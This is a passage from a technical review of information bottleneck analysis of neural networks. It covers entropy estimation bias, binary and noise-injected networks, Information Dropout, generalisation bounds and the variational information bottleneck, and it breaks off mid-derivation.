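Lorenzen and colleagues varied the precision to test this. At 32 bits, almost no information disappeared between layers. At 4 bits, with 16 levels per neuron, more layers became distinguishable and the charts resembled the original binned ones, but the networks fitted the data less well. They concluded that coarse binning ignores information that the network needs. The evidence for this is modest, because accuracy fell only slightly and 30 bins are nearly twice as fine as 16 levels.

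In a further experiment, they first trained the networks for 1,000 epochs on shuffled labels. I(X;T) rose in every layer whose curve they could tell apart. The hidden layers' information about the true labels also rose, most clearly with ReLU, although accuracy did not improve. A layer that distinguishes more inputs also distinguishes more labels, whether or not the rest of the network can use that information.

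On MNIST, the chart showed fitting and compression only when the network was very narrow. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the last three hidden layers of a network with ReLU layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 neurons fitted and then compressed slightly at around 1,500 epochs. The two-neuron layer limited accuracy to about 90%. A network that narrowed only to four neurons gave curves of a similar shape at higher values. Two networks without a bottleneck, one with four layers of ten neurons and one with convolutions, reached about 95% or more, and their hidden layers stayed near the maximum throughout. The maximum is log₂ 70,000, or 16.1 bits, if each of the 70,000 images has its own state. Ten neurons at 8 bits have 2⁸⁰ possible states, which is more than enough for that. Lorenzen and colleagues call the information bottleneck, computed exactly, a limited tool for analysing deep learning.

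### Binary networks

Giving each neuron only two values reduces the number of states. Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, so d neurons carry at most d bits. On the 12-bit task they used hidden layers of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 neurons. I(X;T) started low, and training mainly raised the information about the label, with no separate compression phase. On MNIST, with layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons, I(X;T) fell from the start, while the network was still fitting the labels. Noise never came to dominate the gradients, which the 2017 theory requires for compression.

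Raj and colleagues attribute the low information to the limited expressive power of binary networks, which they think forces the networks to generalise instead of memorising examples. On the 12-bit task, the layer widths already explain much of it, since a layer of two binary neurons can carry at most 2 of the 12 bits. Geiger rejects the stronger claim that binary networks cannot overfit and expects larger ones to overfit. Geiger's review concludes that any fall in the measured information in binary networks is a real loss of information, because their activations have no scale or distances that could shrink.

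The evidence from binary networks still conflicts. Geiger describes an experiment by Nguyen and Choi with binary neurons that switch on at random, with a probability set by the layer below. On the 12-bit task, I(X;T) rose throughout training, even when the training objective penalised it.

### Why the plug-in estimate falls short

Nguyen and Choi calculated the information from the neurons' known switching probabilities. The other measurements, by Lorenzen and colleagues and by Raj and colleagues, use the plug-in estimate, which means counting how often each state occurs and putting the frequencies into the entropy formula. The result is exact if the count covers all the inputs there are. If it covers only a sample, the result tends to be too low, because states missing from the sample count as having probability zero.

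Rare states contribute more to entropy than their probability suggests. Bastos and Montalvão (2025), in *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation*, drew 1,000 samples from a distribution over 1,000 symbols whose entropy was 6.3 bits. Only 141 symbols appeared. The other 859 had a combined probability of 4.7%, yet they caused most of the shortfall in the estimated entropy. A symbol of probability p contributes −p log₂ p to the entropy, and the slope of this function grows without limit as p approaches zero, so missing hundreds of rare symbols adds up to a large error.

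When samples are plentiful, the average shortfall is close to (K − 1)/(2N) nats, where K is the number of states that can occur and N is the number of samples. Seven binary neurons have 128 states, so with 1,000 samples the shortfall is about 0.06 nats, or 0.09 bits. Each extra binary neuron doubles K, which roughly doubles the shortfall.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, simulated this for 1 to 20 independent binary neurons. In each experiment they drew 1,000 samples, with each neuron on with probability 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and they averaged 20 experiments. The true entropy grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The estimate began to fall behind at about seven or eight neurons for all three probabilities. For neurons that are on half the time, the expected estimates are easy to calculate:

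| Binary neurons | Possible states | True entropy (bits) | Average estimate from 1,000 samples (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 4.98 |
| 7 | 128 | 7 | 6.91 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 9.15 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 15 | 9.94 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 9.96 |

The estimate levels off just below log₂ 1,000, which is 9.97 bits. In a layer of 20 neurons, almost every sample has its own state, so the count would look the same whether the true entropy were 20 bits or 200.

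### Does the 8-bit study have too few samples?

Nothnagel and Geiger raise this objection to the earlier studies. Raj and colleagues' layers of 20 binary neurons have about a million possible states, too many for MNIST's tens of thousands of images. In the 8-bit networks, a layer of eight neurons has 2⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁹, states, and by Nothnagel and Geiger's rule a reliable estimate would need about 10³⁵ samples. Many of the 8-bit estimates also lie near log N, at least early in training, which they take as a sign of saturation.

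The rule comes from Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, who worked out how fast the error falls for the least favourable distribution over K states. Up to constant factors, the mean squared errors are

plug-in estimate: (K/N)² + (ln K)²/N

best possible estimator: (K/(N ln K))² + (ln K)²/N

In each formula the first term is the squared bias and the second reflects random variation between samples. The plug-in estimate's bias is small once N is well above K. Its bias falls below the random variation only when N exceeds K²/(ln K)², and beyond that point no other estimator is better by more than a constant factor. Nothnagel and Geiger use this threshold as the condition for a reliable estimate, but an estimate can be accurate with far fewer samples. With ten binary neurons and 5,000 samples, N is less than a quarter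 of the threshold, yet the estimate is on average only about 0.15 bits too low.

Wu and Yang's formulas give these orders of magnitude, leaving out the constants:

| Threshold | Ten binary neurons | Two 8-bit neurons | Eight 8-bit neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some estimator can be accurate: K/ln K | 150 | 5,900 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| The plug-in estimate can be accurate: K | 1,000 | 66,000 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| The plug-in estimate is as efficient as possible: (K/ln K)² | 22,000 | 35 million | 2 × 10³⁵ |

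The figure of 10³⁵ therefore overstates the number of examples an accurate estimate needs by about sixteen orders of magnitude. The estimate for eight 8-bit neurons would still be inaccurate, because no dataset has 10¹⁹ examples.

These thresholds guard against the worst distribution over all K states, and a trained layer may use only a few of those states. Nothnagel and Geiger accept this but reply that nobody knows the true entropy in advance. Even with a known upper limit on the entropy, an accurate estimate could still need a very large number of samples. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2015), in *Adaptive Estimation of Shannon Entropy*, calculated the number needed when the entropy is known to be at most H. For 2⁶⁴ states, an entropy of at most 4 bits and an accuracy of 1 bit, their formula for the plug-in estimate gives about 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ samples.

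For example, suppose a layer is in one state for 15 inputs out of 16, and the remaining inputs are spread evenly over 2⁶⁴ other states. The entropy is 4.3 bits. In a sample of 4,096 inputs, about 256 fall in the rare states, each in a different one, so the plug-in estimate is about 0.8 bits. The sample would look the same if there were only 2⁴⁰ rare states, but the entropy would then be 2.8 bits.

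Whether this objection applies to Lorenzen and colleagues depends on the task. It doesn't apply to the 12-bit task, because they ran all 4,096 patterns through the network, both training and held-out. As in the 2017 count, there is no sampling error, so the entropy they report is exact, however many states the neurons allow. The objection does apply to Nothnagel and Geiger's own measurements, which used only the 20% of patterns held out for validation, about 800. They therefore had to mark their layers of eight and ten binary neurons as unreliable, though using all 4,096 patterns would have given exact values.

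On MNIST the objection holds. The 70,000 images are a sample of the digits people might write, and the calculation is exact only for a random draw from those images. Lorenzen and colleagues state that they leave out the uncertainty from using a finite sample. The error is probably tolerable in the two-neuron layer. If the digits were spread evenly over its 65,536 states, the estimate would fall about 0.8 bits short of 16, and the shortfall is usually smaller if the layer uses fewer states. In a layer of eight 8-bit neurons, a value near 16.1 bits shows only that the network gives nearly every image its own state. The information about digits in general could be anywhere from about that value to 64 bits.

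Which of the two readings to use depends on the question. The count is enough to tell whether a network merges the examples in a given dataset. A theory of generalisation concerns new inputs, so it must use the value for the whole population.

Better estimators help only up to a point. Bastos and Montalvão compared the plug-in estimate with several alternatives on distributions over 1,000 symbols, and three methods that allow for unseen symbols had much smaller errors when there were fewer samples than symbols. But Wu and Yang's lower limit on the number of samples applies to every estimator, and it rules out accurate entropy estimates even for eight 8-bit neurons. The problem is worse for language models, where a layer of 1,000 neurons at 4 bits each can have up to 4,000 bits of entropy, while the plug-in estimate from a billion samples cannot exceed 30 bits.

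### Compression in 375 binary networks

Nothnagel and Geiger therefore kept mostly to layers of at most ten binary neurons. They trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 set-ups, on the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The networks had binary activations and full-precision weights. For the image datasets, they computed the information from the 10,000 test images, which is enough for a ten-neuron layer. Many of the set-ups differed only in the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training.

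They measured compression as the drop from the highest value of I(X;T) during training to its average over the last 50 epochs, as a share of the highest value. Every dataset showed some compression, and in a large majority of networks the drop was at least 25%. But any network whose information peaks before the end of training gets a positive score, so this is weaker evidence for a compression phase than it seems. In the networks that Nothnagel and Geiger examined closely, the peak came in the first epoch. Random initial weights give each input a nearly random on-off pattern, which has high entropy. In an ordinary network, small initial activations keep the binned estimate low, so it has to rise before it can fall.

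The close-ups also show that the same score can stand for different events:

- On MNIST, a network with layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 neurons compressed within the first hundred epochs and ended with slightly more than 3.3 bits in its last hidden layer. That is log₂ 10, so the layer had nearly settled on one pattern per digit. Accuracy was 96.8%.
- On FashionMNIST, the last hidden layer of a small network lost information for a time and then regained it, until it held as much as the layer before. The two layers then carried the same information in different codes, which made the last one redundant.
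- On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network shed information about the input before it had gained much about the label, and reached only 53.3% accuracy.

### Does less information go with better accuracy?

If compression made networks generalise, the networks with less information at the end of training should be more accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1 and depends only on the order of the values. A negative correlation means that networks with less information were more accurate. For the last hidden layer, which had ten neurons in all these networks, they found:

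| Network | MNIST | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 | −0.76 | −0.36 |
| Convolutional, then layers of 120, 84 and 10 | −0.57 | −0.29 (not significant) |
| Layers of 50, 10 and 10 | +0.38 | +0.77 |
| Hourglass: narrows to 2–10 neurons, then widens to 20 | +0.78 | +0.60 |
| Bottleneck: narrows to 2–10 neurons before the last layer | +0.68 | +0.86 |

On the 12-bit task the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.60, and on CIFAR-10 they ranged from −0.64 to +0.49. Of the 19 correlations in the study, 12 were significantly positive, 4 significantly negative and 3 not significant.

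The strongest positive correlations arise because the bottleneck and hourglass groups include networks with a layer of only two binary neurons. Such a layer has four states, so the network can give at most four different answers to a ten-class problem and cannot exceed about 40% accuracy. Widening that layer raises both the information and the accuracy. These correlations show the undisputed point that too little capacity lowers accuracy.

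The negative values are not clean evidence for compression either. In the network behind the −0.76, stronger weight decay raised the information and lowered the accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger interpret this as underfitting, where a network is too constrained to learn the task, so the correlation reflects the harm done by excessive weight decay. They cannot yet explain why regularisation should increase I(X;T). In a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, more weight decay lowered the information, as the theory would predict, while accuracy first rose and then fell. Compression would therefore appear to help or hurt that network depending on whether a study tried only weak or only strong weight decay.

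Nothnagel and Geiger's explanation for the mixed signs is that a representation can lose information either by dropping irrelevant detail or by becoming useless for the task. I(X;T) does not distinguish these cases. Ten equally common classes have an entropy of 3.3 bits, so a layer with less information than that cannot identify every label. These results do not establish how much information above 3.3 bits is too much.

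This evidence bears indirectly on whether compression works as a regulariser, a means of preventing overfitting, because none of the 375 networks had I(X;T) in its training objective. But it undercuts the argument that lower information generally indicates better generalisation, and it suggests that anyone who penalises I(X;T) has to tune the penalty for each task and architecture.

Results are similarly mixed for networks with continuous, noisy activations. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) trained about 500 such networks, including a set with an explicit information penalty of varying strength. In that set, information and test accuracy were positively correlated (rank correlation 0.74). The penalty ranged from strong enough to cause underfitting to so weak that it hardly constrained the networks, and most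 of the gain in accuracy came from relaxing it.

Adilova and colleagues also measured how tightly the activations of each class cluster, because people often assume that low information and tight clusters go together. In most of their networks, tighter clusters came with more information, but in some training set-ups the relation reversed. They suggest that both quantities depend on how well the network generalises. If so, a correlation between information and accuracy, in noisy or in binary networks, cannot show what would happen if training forced the information down.

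## Adding Gaussian noise to every hidden layer

Adding Gaussian noise to the activations makes I(X;T) finite without rounding them. Unlike the entropy of rounded activations, the result changes smoothly with the weights. It also depends heavily on the noise level σ, which the researcher chooses.

### A network that runs on noisy activations

In the noisy network of Goldfeld and colleagues, each hidden layer computes its usual function of the layer before and then adds an independent random number to every neuron:

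T_ℓ = S_ℓ + Z_ℓ, with S_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_ℓ₋₁)

S_ℓ is the clean activation vector, f_ℓ can be any kind of layer, and each entry of Z_ℓ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Every layer except the output layer adds noise. The next layer receives the noisy vector, in training and in use, so the data processing inequality holds for the true mutual information values. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, call this noise intrinsic to the system. In the dispute over binning, Saxe and colleagues also assumed Gaussian noise for their kernel density estimates, but only for the measurement, not in the network's computation.

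Goldfeld and colleagues wanted their noisy networks to resemble the ones people use. To check this, they trained small convolutional tanh networks on MNIST from eight random starting points per setting and counted the errors on 10,000 validation images:

| Noise during training | Average errors |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| σ = 0.05 | 50 |
| σ = 0.1 | 51 |
| σ = 0.2 | 86 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2,200 |
| Dropout (a random 20% of activations set to zero) | 39 |

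They switched the noise off for this test, so the counts reflect how noisy training affects the weights, not how well a network classifies while the noise is on. The internal activations of the networks trained with little noise also pointed in similar directions to those of the ordinary network, and the similarity weakened as σ grew.

### The noise level sets the ceiling

The amount of information that can pass through one noisy neuron has a simple upper limit. For continuous variables, differential entropy takes the place of entropy:

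h(T) = −∫ p(t) log₂ p(t) dt

It can be negative, but differences between two such entropies still measure information, so I(X;T) = h(T) − h(T|X).

In the first hidden layer, someone who knows X is uncertain only about the noise, which gives h(T|X) = ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Let P be the mean square of the clean activation. The variance of T is then at most P + σ², and among all distributions with a given variance the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so h(T) is at most ½ log₂(2πe(P + σ²)). Subtracting the two gives

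I(X;T) ≤ ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²)

The same limit applies in later layers, because noise from earlier layers can only remove further information.

A tanh neuron has P of at most 1, and at P = 1 it can carry up to 3.3 bits when σ = 0.1 and up to 6.6 bits when σ = 0.01. Each tenfold cut in σ adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and the limit goes to infinity as σ approaches zero. The data and the task affect this limit only through P.

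A layer of d neurons can carry d times as much information as one neuron, so noise hardly constrains a wide layer. The MNIST networks had a layer of 128 neurons, which can carry up to about 149 bits even at σ = 0.5. Identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits, so the 2,200 errors at that setting probably come from the difficulty of learning under so much noise, not from a shortage of capacity.

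### Estimating the information

The limit is easy to compute, but the actual value depends on the full distribution of the activations. Goldfeld and colleagues estimate h(T) and h(T|X) separately, and knowing the noise distribution exactly helps a lot.

For h(T), they run n inputs through the network and record the clean vector sᵢ for each one, just before the layer adds its noise. The noise surrounds each of these vectors with a Gaussian cloud of width σ. If φ_σ is the density of the noise, the density of T is approximately the mixture

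g(t) = (1/n) Σ φ_σ(t − sᵢ)

and the entropy of g is the estimate of h(T).

For h(T|X), they take one input x and run it through the network many times, with fresh noise in the earlier layers each time. This gives a set of clean vectors for x alone, and so a second mixture, gₓ. The first layer needs no such runs, because no earlier layer adds noise and the exact value is (d/2) log₂(2πeσ²). The estimate is the entropy of the overall mixture minus the average entropy of the mixtures for the fixed inputs:

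Î = h(g) − (1/n) Σ h(gₓ)

Goldfeld and colleagues call this the sample propagation estimator. The entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no closed-form expression, so the computer draws random points from each mixture and averages −log₂ of the mixture's density at those points. This sampling adds negligible error.

Suppose there are two equally common inputs and one first-layer neuron. If the two activations are equal before noise is added, the information is 0 bits. If they are 2σ apart, it is 0.49 bits, at 4σ it is 0.91 bits, and at 10σ it is almost 1 bit. The estimator therefore measures how many groups of activations an observer could tell apart through the noise.

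### How many samples the estimate takes

For a layer of d neurons with activations between −1 and 1, Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the average error, for the worst possible distribution of inputs, is at most

(8cᵈ + d ln(1 + 1/σ²)) / (4√n) nats

where c does not depend on n or d. At any width, halving this bound takes four times as many samples. A kernel estimator that makes no use of the known noise can do far worse: at ten neurons, the rate that Goldfeld and colleagues quote for one such method implies 64 times as many. Their companion paper, *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019), traces the advantage to the Gaussian blurring, without which convergence slows as the dimension rises.

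The bound grows exponentially with width through the term cᵈ. In an explicit version of the bound on each entropy, for σ below 1, this factor is (2/σ)ᵈ, so at σ = 0.1 each additional neuron multiplies the bound by about 20. Goldfeld and colleagues also prove that any good estimator needs a number of samples exponential in d. For their own estimator at σ around 0.1, they show that the worst-case bias stays substantial unless n exceeds about 2^(0.99d), which is roughly 900,000 samples for 20 neurons and 10³⁸ for 128.

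Their main experiment used the small network from 2017, whose widest hidden layer has ten neurons. The theorem requires 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of about 0.8 nats (1.2 bits), more than they had the computing power to process. They gradually reduced the number of samples at a few points on each curve and found that using more than 4 million did not change the estimates.

Repeated estimates can agree and still be wrong, as the paper's appendix points out, because they may share a bias that no test on the data reveals. The risk is probably small for this network, which has only 4,096 possible inputs. This means 4,096 centres describe the first hidden layer exactly, and in later layers the earlier noise only spreads each centre into a cloud. In a wide layer of an image network, agreement between estimates would be weak evidence that they are correct.

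### How merging points lowers the information

With an estimate they trusted, Goldfeld and colleagues could ask what makes the information fall. They began with a single tanh neuron, σ = 0.01 and four inputs: −3, −1 and 1 in one class, and 3 in the other. Training settled on a bias of about −2.3w for weight w, which places the steep part of the tanh curve between the inputs 1 and 3. The clean activation is then tanh(w(x − 2.3)), and the information follows from how many of the four values differ by more than a few hundredths:

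| Weight w | Activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Groups the noise leaves distinct | I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.99, −0.93, −0.57, 0.34 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86, 0.60 | 3 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00, 0.97 | 2 | 0.8 bits |

As the weight grows, the four points first spread apart, and then the three in the same class reach the lower end of the tanh curve one after another. In the experiment, the information dipped around step 1,000, when the second point merged with the first, and again around step 10,000, when the third did. It ended at 0.8 bits, the entropy of the label, so the neuron had discarded everything except the class.

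At a higher noise level σ, the three points of the first class are indistinguishable at every weight, so the information only rises as the two classes move apart. Whether the same training run shows a compression phase depends on σ.

Saxe and colleagues had attributed compression to activation functions that saturate at both ends. Goldfeld and colleagues built a counterexample with eight inputs and two leaky ReLU neurons, which never saturate. Gradient descent shrank the spacing between four inputs of the same class, and the information fell. Goldfeld and colleagues chose the starting weights to make the effect visible, so the example shows that compression without saturation is possible, but not how common it is.

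### The 2017 test network with noise

The 12-bit test network behaved like the single neuron on a larger scale. Goldfeld and colleagues trained several versions:

| Version | σ | Test accuracy | Information in the later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 0.005 | 97% | Rises, then falls |
| Tanh, weights kept near orthonormal | 0.005 | 98% | No fall after small early fluctuations |
| Tanh | 0.01 | 97% | Falls very slightly |
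| Linear | 0.01 | 89% | Falls |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 96% | Almost constant |

In the first version, the information in the three-neuron layer grew until epoch 28, while the points spread out along a curve. Around epoch 80 the points began to cluster and the information dropped. Later, the saturating neurons pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations, and the information dropped again.

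For the second version, they added a correction after every training step:

W ← W − α(WWᵀ − I)W

The orthonormality penalty pulls the rows of each weight matrix W towards unit length and right angles to one another, with a small α setting its strength. With this penalty, the weights could no longer grow large enough to saturate most neurons, no tight clusters formed, and compression disappeared. The linear version also shows that compression does not require saturation, because its points formed clusters as the layers narrowed.

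Doubling σ from 0.005 to 0.01 nearly removed the compression from the tanh network, although its neurons still saturated and its points still clustered. With more noise, the noise clouds around points of the same class overlap from the start, so pulling those points closer loses little information, while moving the classes apart adds some. A fall in I(X;T) is therefore evidence of clustering only when the noise is small compared with the distances between points of the same class. However, accurate estimation needs the most samples when the noise is small. Goldfeld and colleagues advise tuning σ for the network's accuracy, but say they sometimes raised it to make estimation feasible.

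These results also support the geometric interpretation of the binning experiments. With bins ten times as wide as σ, the binned entropy of the noisy network rose and fell with I(X;T), though the values differed. The layers of an ordinary MNIST network are too wide for binning a whole layer to show clustering. When neurons were binned one at a time, however, most of those in the first fully connected layer lost entropy steadily over 128 epochs. In the two fully connected layers, but not in the others, distances between images of the same class separated from distances between images of different classes after a single epoch.

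### Why Goldfeld and colleagues doubt that compression helps

In the unconstrained tanh network, the test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200 and kept rising until training ended, while the fourth and fifth layers were still compressing. The network with near-orthonormal weights showed no compression, and its test loss never rose. The network that kept more information generalised better, so Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that compression and generalisation may not be causally related.

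The comparison is between two networks one percentage point apart, and the constraint on the weights may improve generalisation by itself, as many constraints do. This result adds to Saxe and colleagues' examples of networks that generalise well without compressing, but it cannot rule out that compression helps in other cases. Goldfeld and colleagues call for further study.

Low information does not guarantee clustering. Adilova and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which each class has a centre, the clean activations scatter around it with spread s, and the network adds noise with standard deviation σ. A neuron then carries ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²) bits of information about the input beyond its label, which is 0.5 bits at s = σ = 0.1. This falls to 0.007 bits if the clusters tighten to s = 0.01, or if the noise rises to σ = 1 while s stays at 0.1. Only tightening the clusters changes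 their measure of clustering.

### Enlarging the activations

In the formula ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²), the researcher fixes the noise variance σ² but not the signal power P. Unless the activations are limited, a network can raise P until the noise no longer matters. A linear or ReLU layer can do this with the rescaling that Saxe and colleagues used in their argument against binning, for example by making its activations ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller. Because the noise here is part of the network, the rescaling also reduces the noise relative to the signal and makes predictions more reliable, so ordinary training tends to favour it.

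In the ReLU test network, neurons saturated at zero, which pulls points together, but on the positive side the clouds could move apart without limit. Goldfeld and colleagues attribute the nearly constant information to these two effects cancelling out. When they kept the weights close to orthonormal, the clouds stopped moving apart late in training, and the information rose and then levelled off.

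Noise alone therefore limits information only if something also bounds the scale. Tanh does so by construction. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020), in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, do it with a penalty on the squared size of the noisy activations:

prediction loss + γ · E‖T‖²

where γ sets the strength. They arrived at the pairing from the opposite problem. Without noise, a network can lower the differential entropy of its activations indefinitely by shrinking them, and its training error does not change until the computer's rounding destroys the values. With noise, the entropy of T cannot fall below that of the noise, which is zero for σ of about 0.24. The noise makes shrinking pointless and the penalty makes enlarging costly. On ResNet-18 image classifiers, a stronger penalty lowered the entropy of the representation at some cost in test performance.

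Even when each neuron is bounded, a wide layer can reduce the effect of the noise by repeating a value across neurons. If 100 neurons hold the same number, averaging them cuts the noise's standard deviation tenfold, so at σ = 0.1 the group can carry 6.6 bits about that number, as much as a single neuron at σ = 0.01.

### Multiplicative noise and Information Dropout

If the activations are multiplied by random noise, so that T = ε · f(X), scaling up f does not change the information, because the noise in T grows by the same factor. For positive activations, the logarithm of T is the logarithm of f plus noise, so the information depends only on the ratios between activations. The network can still gain information by spreading its activations over a wider range of ratios.

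Ordinary dropout multiplies each activation by 0 or 1, so sometimes every activation passes through unchanged, and the information is not finite for continuous inputs. The noise has to be continuous. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer showed in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) that dropout with continuous noise keeps I(X;T) finite. The first proof covered ReLU networks, and Adilova and colleagues have since extended it to smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. The result requires bounded inputs with a bounded density.

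Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, let the network choose the amount of multiplicative noise for every neuron and every input. The logarithm of ε is normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation α(x), which the network computes from the input x. For ReLU neurons, the training objective is

prediction loss − β · Σ log₂ α(x)

where the sum runs over the neurons. Halving α for one neuron, which lets more detail through, costs β times 1 bit. The network can therefore spend its precision on the parts of an image that matter and drown the rest.

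The penalty comes from the upper bound on I(X;T) that replaces the true distribution of T with a convenient one. For ReLU neurons, Achille and Soatto use a density proportional to 1/t because it has no preferred scale. This density integrates to infinity over the positive numbers, so it isn't a probability distribution and the bound contains an arbitrary constant. The penalty therefore ranks noise settings correctly but doesn't measure the information in bits. For softplus neurons, they use a proper distribution, which gives a true bound. In both cases they treat the neurons as independent, so the penalty also discourages neurons from duplicating one another.

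They tested whether the network discards irrelevant detail using images that contain one handwritten digit and 21 distracting fragments. At small β, the first layers passed on both. At larger β, the layers dropped the distractors as soon as their filters covered enough of the image to recognise them, and a map of the penalty showed where the digit was. They also pasted handwritten digits over CIFAR-10 photographs, trained a network to classify the photographs, and trained a second network to read the digit from the first network's representation. As β rose, the second network read the digits less accurately, while the first classified the photographs more accurately. This result measures only what one trained network could recover from the noisy representation, so it does not prove that the information about the digit was gone.

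Information Dropout improved accuracy mostly in small networks. In small networks on MNIST, it beat both binary dropout and log-normal noise of the same variance that did not adapt to the input. Binary dropout removes a fixed share of an already small capacity, and Achille and Soatto suggest that the adaptive noise preserves the information the task needs. On CIFAR-10, in a network with a quarter of its usual filters, raising β lowered the test error up to a point, then increased it drastically.

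Achille and Soatto kept α below 0.7 because very strong noise hurt generalisation. This limits the variance of ε to about 1 and weakens the link between the noise and information. If a neuron's activations for two inputs differ tenfold, they remain more than three standard deviations apart on a log scale, so the noise alone cannot stop the neuron from carrying information. To do that, the network must also make the neuron's clean activations similar across inputs.

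### A generalisation bound for noisy copies

Adding noise to a network makes it different from the ordinary network that people want to understand. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to carry a result from one to the other. The paper studies the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's average loss on new data and on its n training examples.

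An earlier conjecture bounded the gap by roughly √(2^I(X;T) / 2n). With 50,000 examples and 20 bits of information, that is 3.2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. For a representation that does not depend on the training examples, Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a bound that grows roughly as

√((I(X;T|Y) + 1) / n)

where I(X;T|Y) is the information about the input beyond what the label already gives. For 20 bits this is about 0.02, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

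Representations usually depend on the training examples, and then low information about the input is not enough to ensure good generalisation. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues had constructed a case in which the layers overfit although I(X;T) is small. Kawaguchi and colleagues' main theorem therefore adds a second quantity under the root, the information that the learned layers contain about the training set. Fitting the layers closely to the examples can lower I(X;T|Y), but it raises this second term.

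For a deterministic network with infinite I(X;T), the bound is infinite too. Kawaguchi and colleagues handle this by making a copy of the network that adds Gaussian noise to one layer. The copy has finite information, so the theorem applies to it, and the original's loss differs from the copy's by a limited amount. Up to a constant factor, the result is

gap of the original ≤ bound for the noisy copy + σ√d · L · √ln(2/δ)

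Here L is the largest rate at which the loss can change as the activations change, d is the number of neurons, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. More noise lowers the information in the first term and raises the second term. A tenfold increase in σ removes at most 3.3 bits per neuron and multiplies the second term by ten. A researcher can still choose σ, but can no longer use it to make the bound arbitrarily small. The same reasoning applies to binning, with bin width in place of σ.

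In an experiment with 540 CIFAR-10 networks, Kawaguchi and colleagues added noise only to measure information. The lowest information in any layer had a correlation of 0.71 with the generalisation gap in the loss, and including the information in the weights raised this to 0.85. By rank correlation, however, information averaged over the layers did nearly as well without the weight information (0.85) as the best combination did (0.86).

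This does not contradict the earlier findings that networks with more information are often more accurate. A network that has barely learned its task has low information, a small gap and poor accuracy. Kawaguchi and colleagues present limiting information as one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one.

### Compressing before estimating

Goldfeld and colleagues' method works only for narrow layers, because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of dimensions first. Real images have far fewer independent features than pixels, so a second network, called an autoencoder, can learn to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. If the compression loses no information, the mutual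 information is unchanged, and the estimator needs only as many samples as those few numbers require.

A summary of X can have a small squared error and still lose all the information X contains about T. Butakov and colleagues prove this for principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Suppose X has two coordinates, one that varies widely and is unrelated to T, and one that varies slightly and determines T. The one-number summary with the least squared error keeps only the first coordinate, so the measured information drops to zero, however large it was. Discarding part of X is harmless if that part is noise independent of everything else, but researchers seldom know this beforehand.

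The method worked well on artificial images with a known amount of mutual information. The tests used 5,000 samples, with images of up to 32 by 32 pixels showing blobs or rectangles described by two or four numbers. The best of the four estimators, which used distances to nearest neighbours, stayed close to the true values after compression, but all four failed completely on the raw images. These tests favoured the method because the number of hidden features was small and known.

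Butakov and colleagues then trained a convolutional MNIST classifier with weak multiplicative Gaussian noise after each layer. They compressed the images with an autoencoder and each layer's output with principal component analysis, in both cases to four numbers. They found no clear large-scale compression phase. Information rose and fell several times, in a pattern that varied by layer. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the training loss, but they think this link needs more evidence.

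MNIST images have an estimated 12 or 13 independent features, so four components leave out much of the information. By the data processing inequality, the information between two summaries can't exceed the information between the full vectors. A fall in the measured value can therefore mean either that the layer lost information or that the information moved into directions the four components omit.

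## The variational information bottleneck

Penalising I(X;T) requires only an upper bound that changes smoothly with the weights, not the exact value. Alemi and colleagues built such a bound in 2016. It takes almost no compute, even in layers far too wide for the sampling estimators used for noisy networks. But the bound can be far above the true information, and the method does not measure the gap.

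### From the objective to a trainable loss

The method makes one hidden layer random. The first part of the network, the encoder, uses the input x to compute a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each neuron in that layer, and training adjusts both. The layer's output T is drawn from the normal distributions with these values, which have joint density p(t|x). The rest of the network, the decoder, turns T into a probability for each label, q(y|t).

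The encoder receives the input but never the label, so p(t|x,y) = p(t|x). Together with the data, this fixes two further distributions:

p(t) = ∫ p(x) p(t|x) dx  and  p(y|t) = ∫ p(x) p(y|x) p(t|x) dx / p(t)

Both integrals run over all possible inputs, so a network cannot compute them. Each term in the objective I(T;Y) − βI(X;T) contains one of these distributions, and the derivation replaces both.

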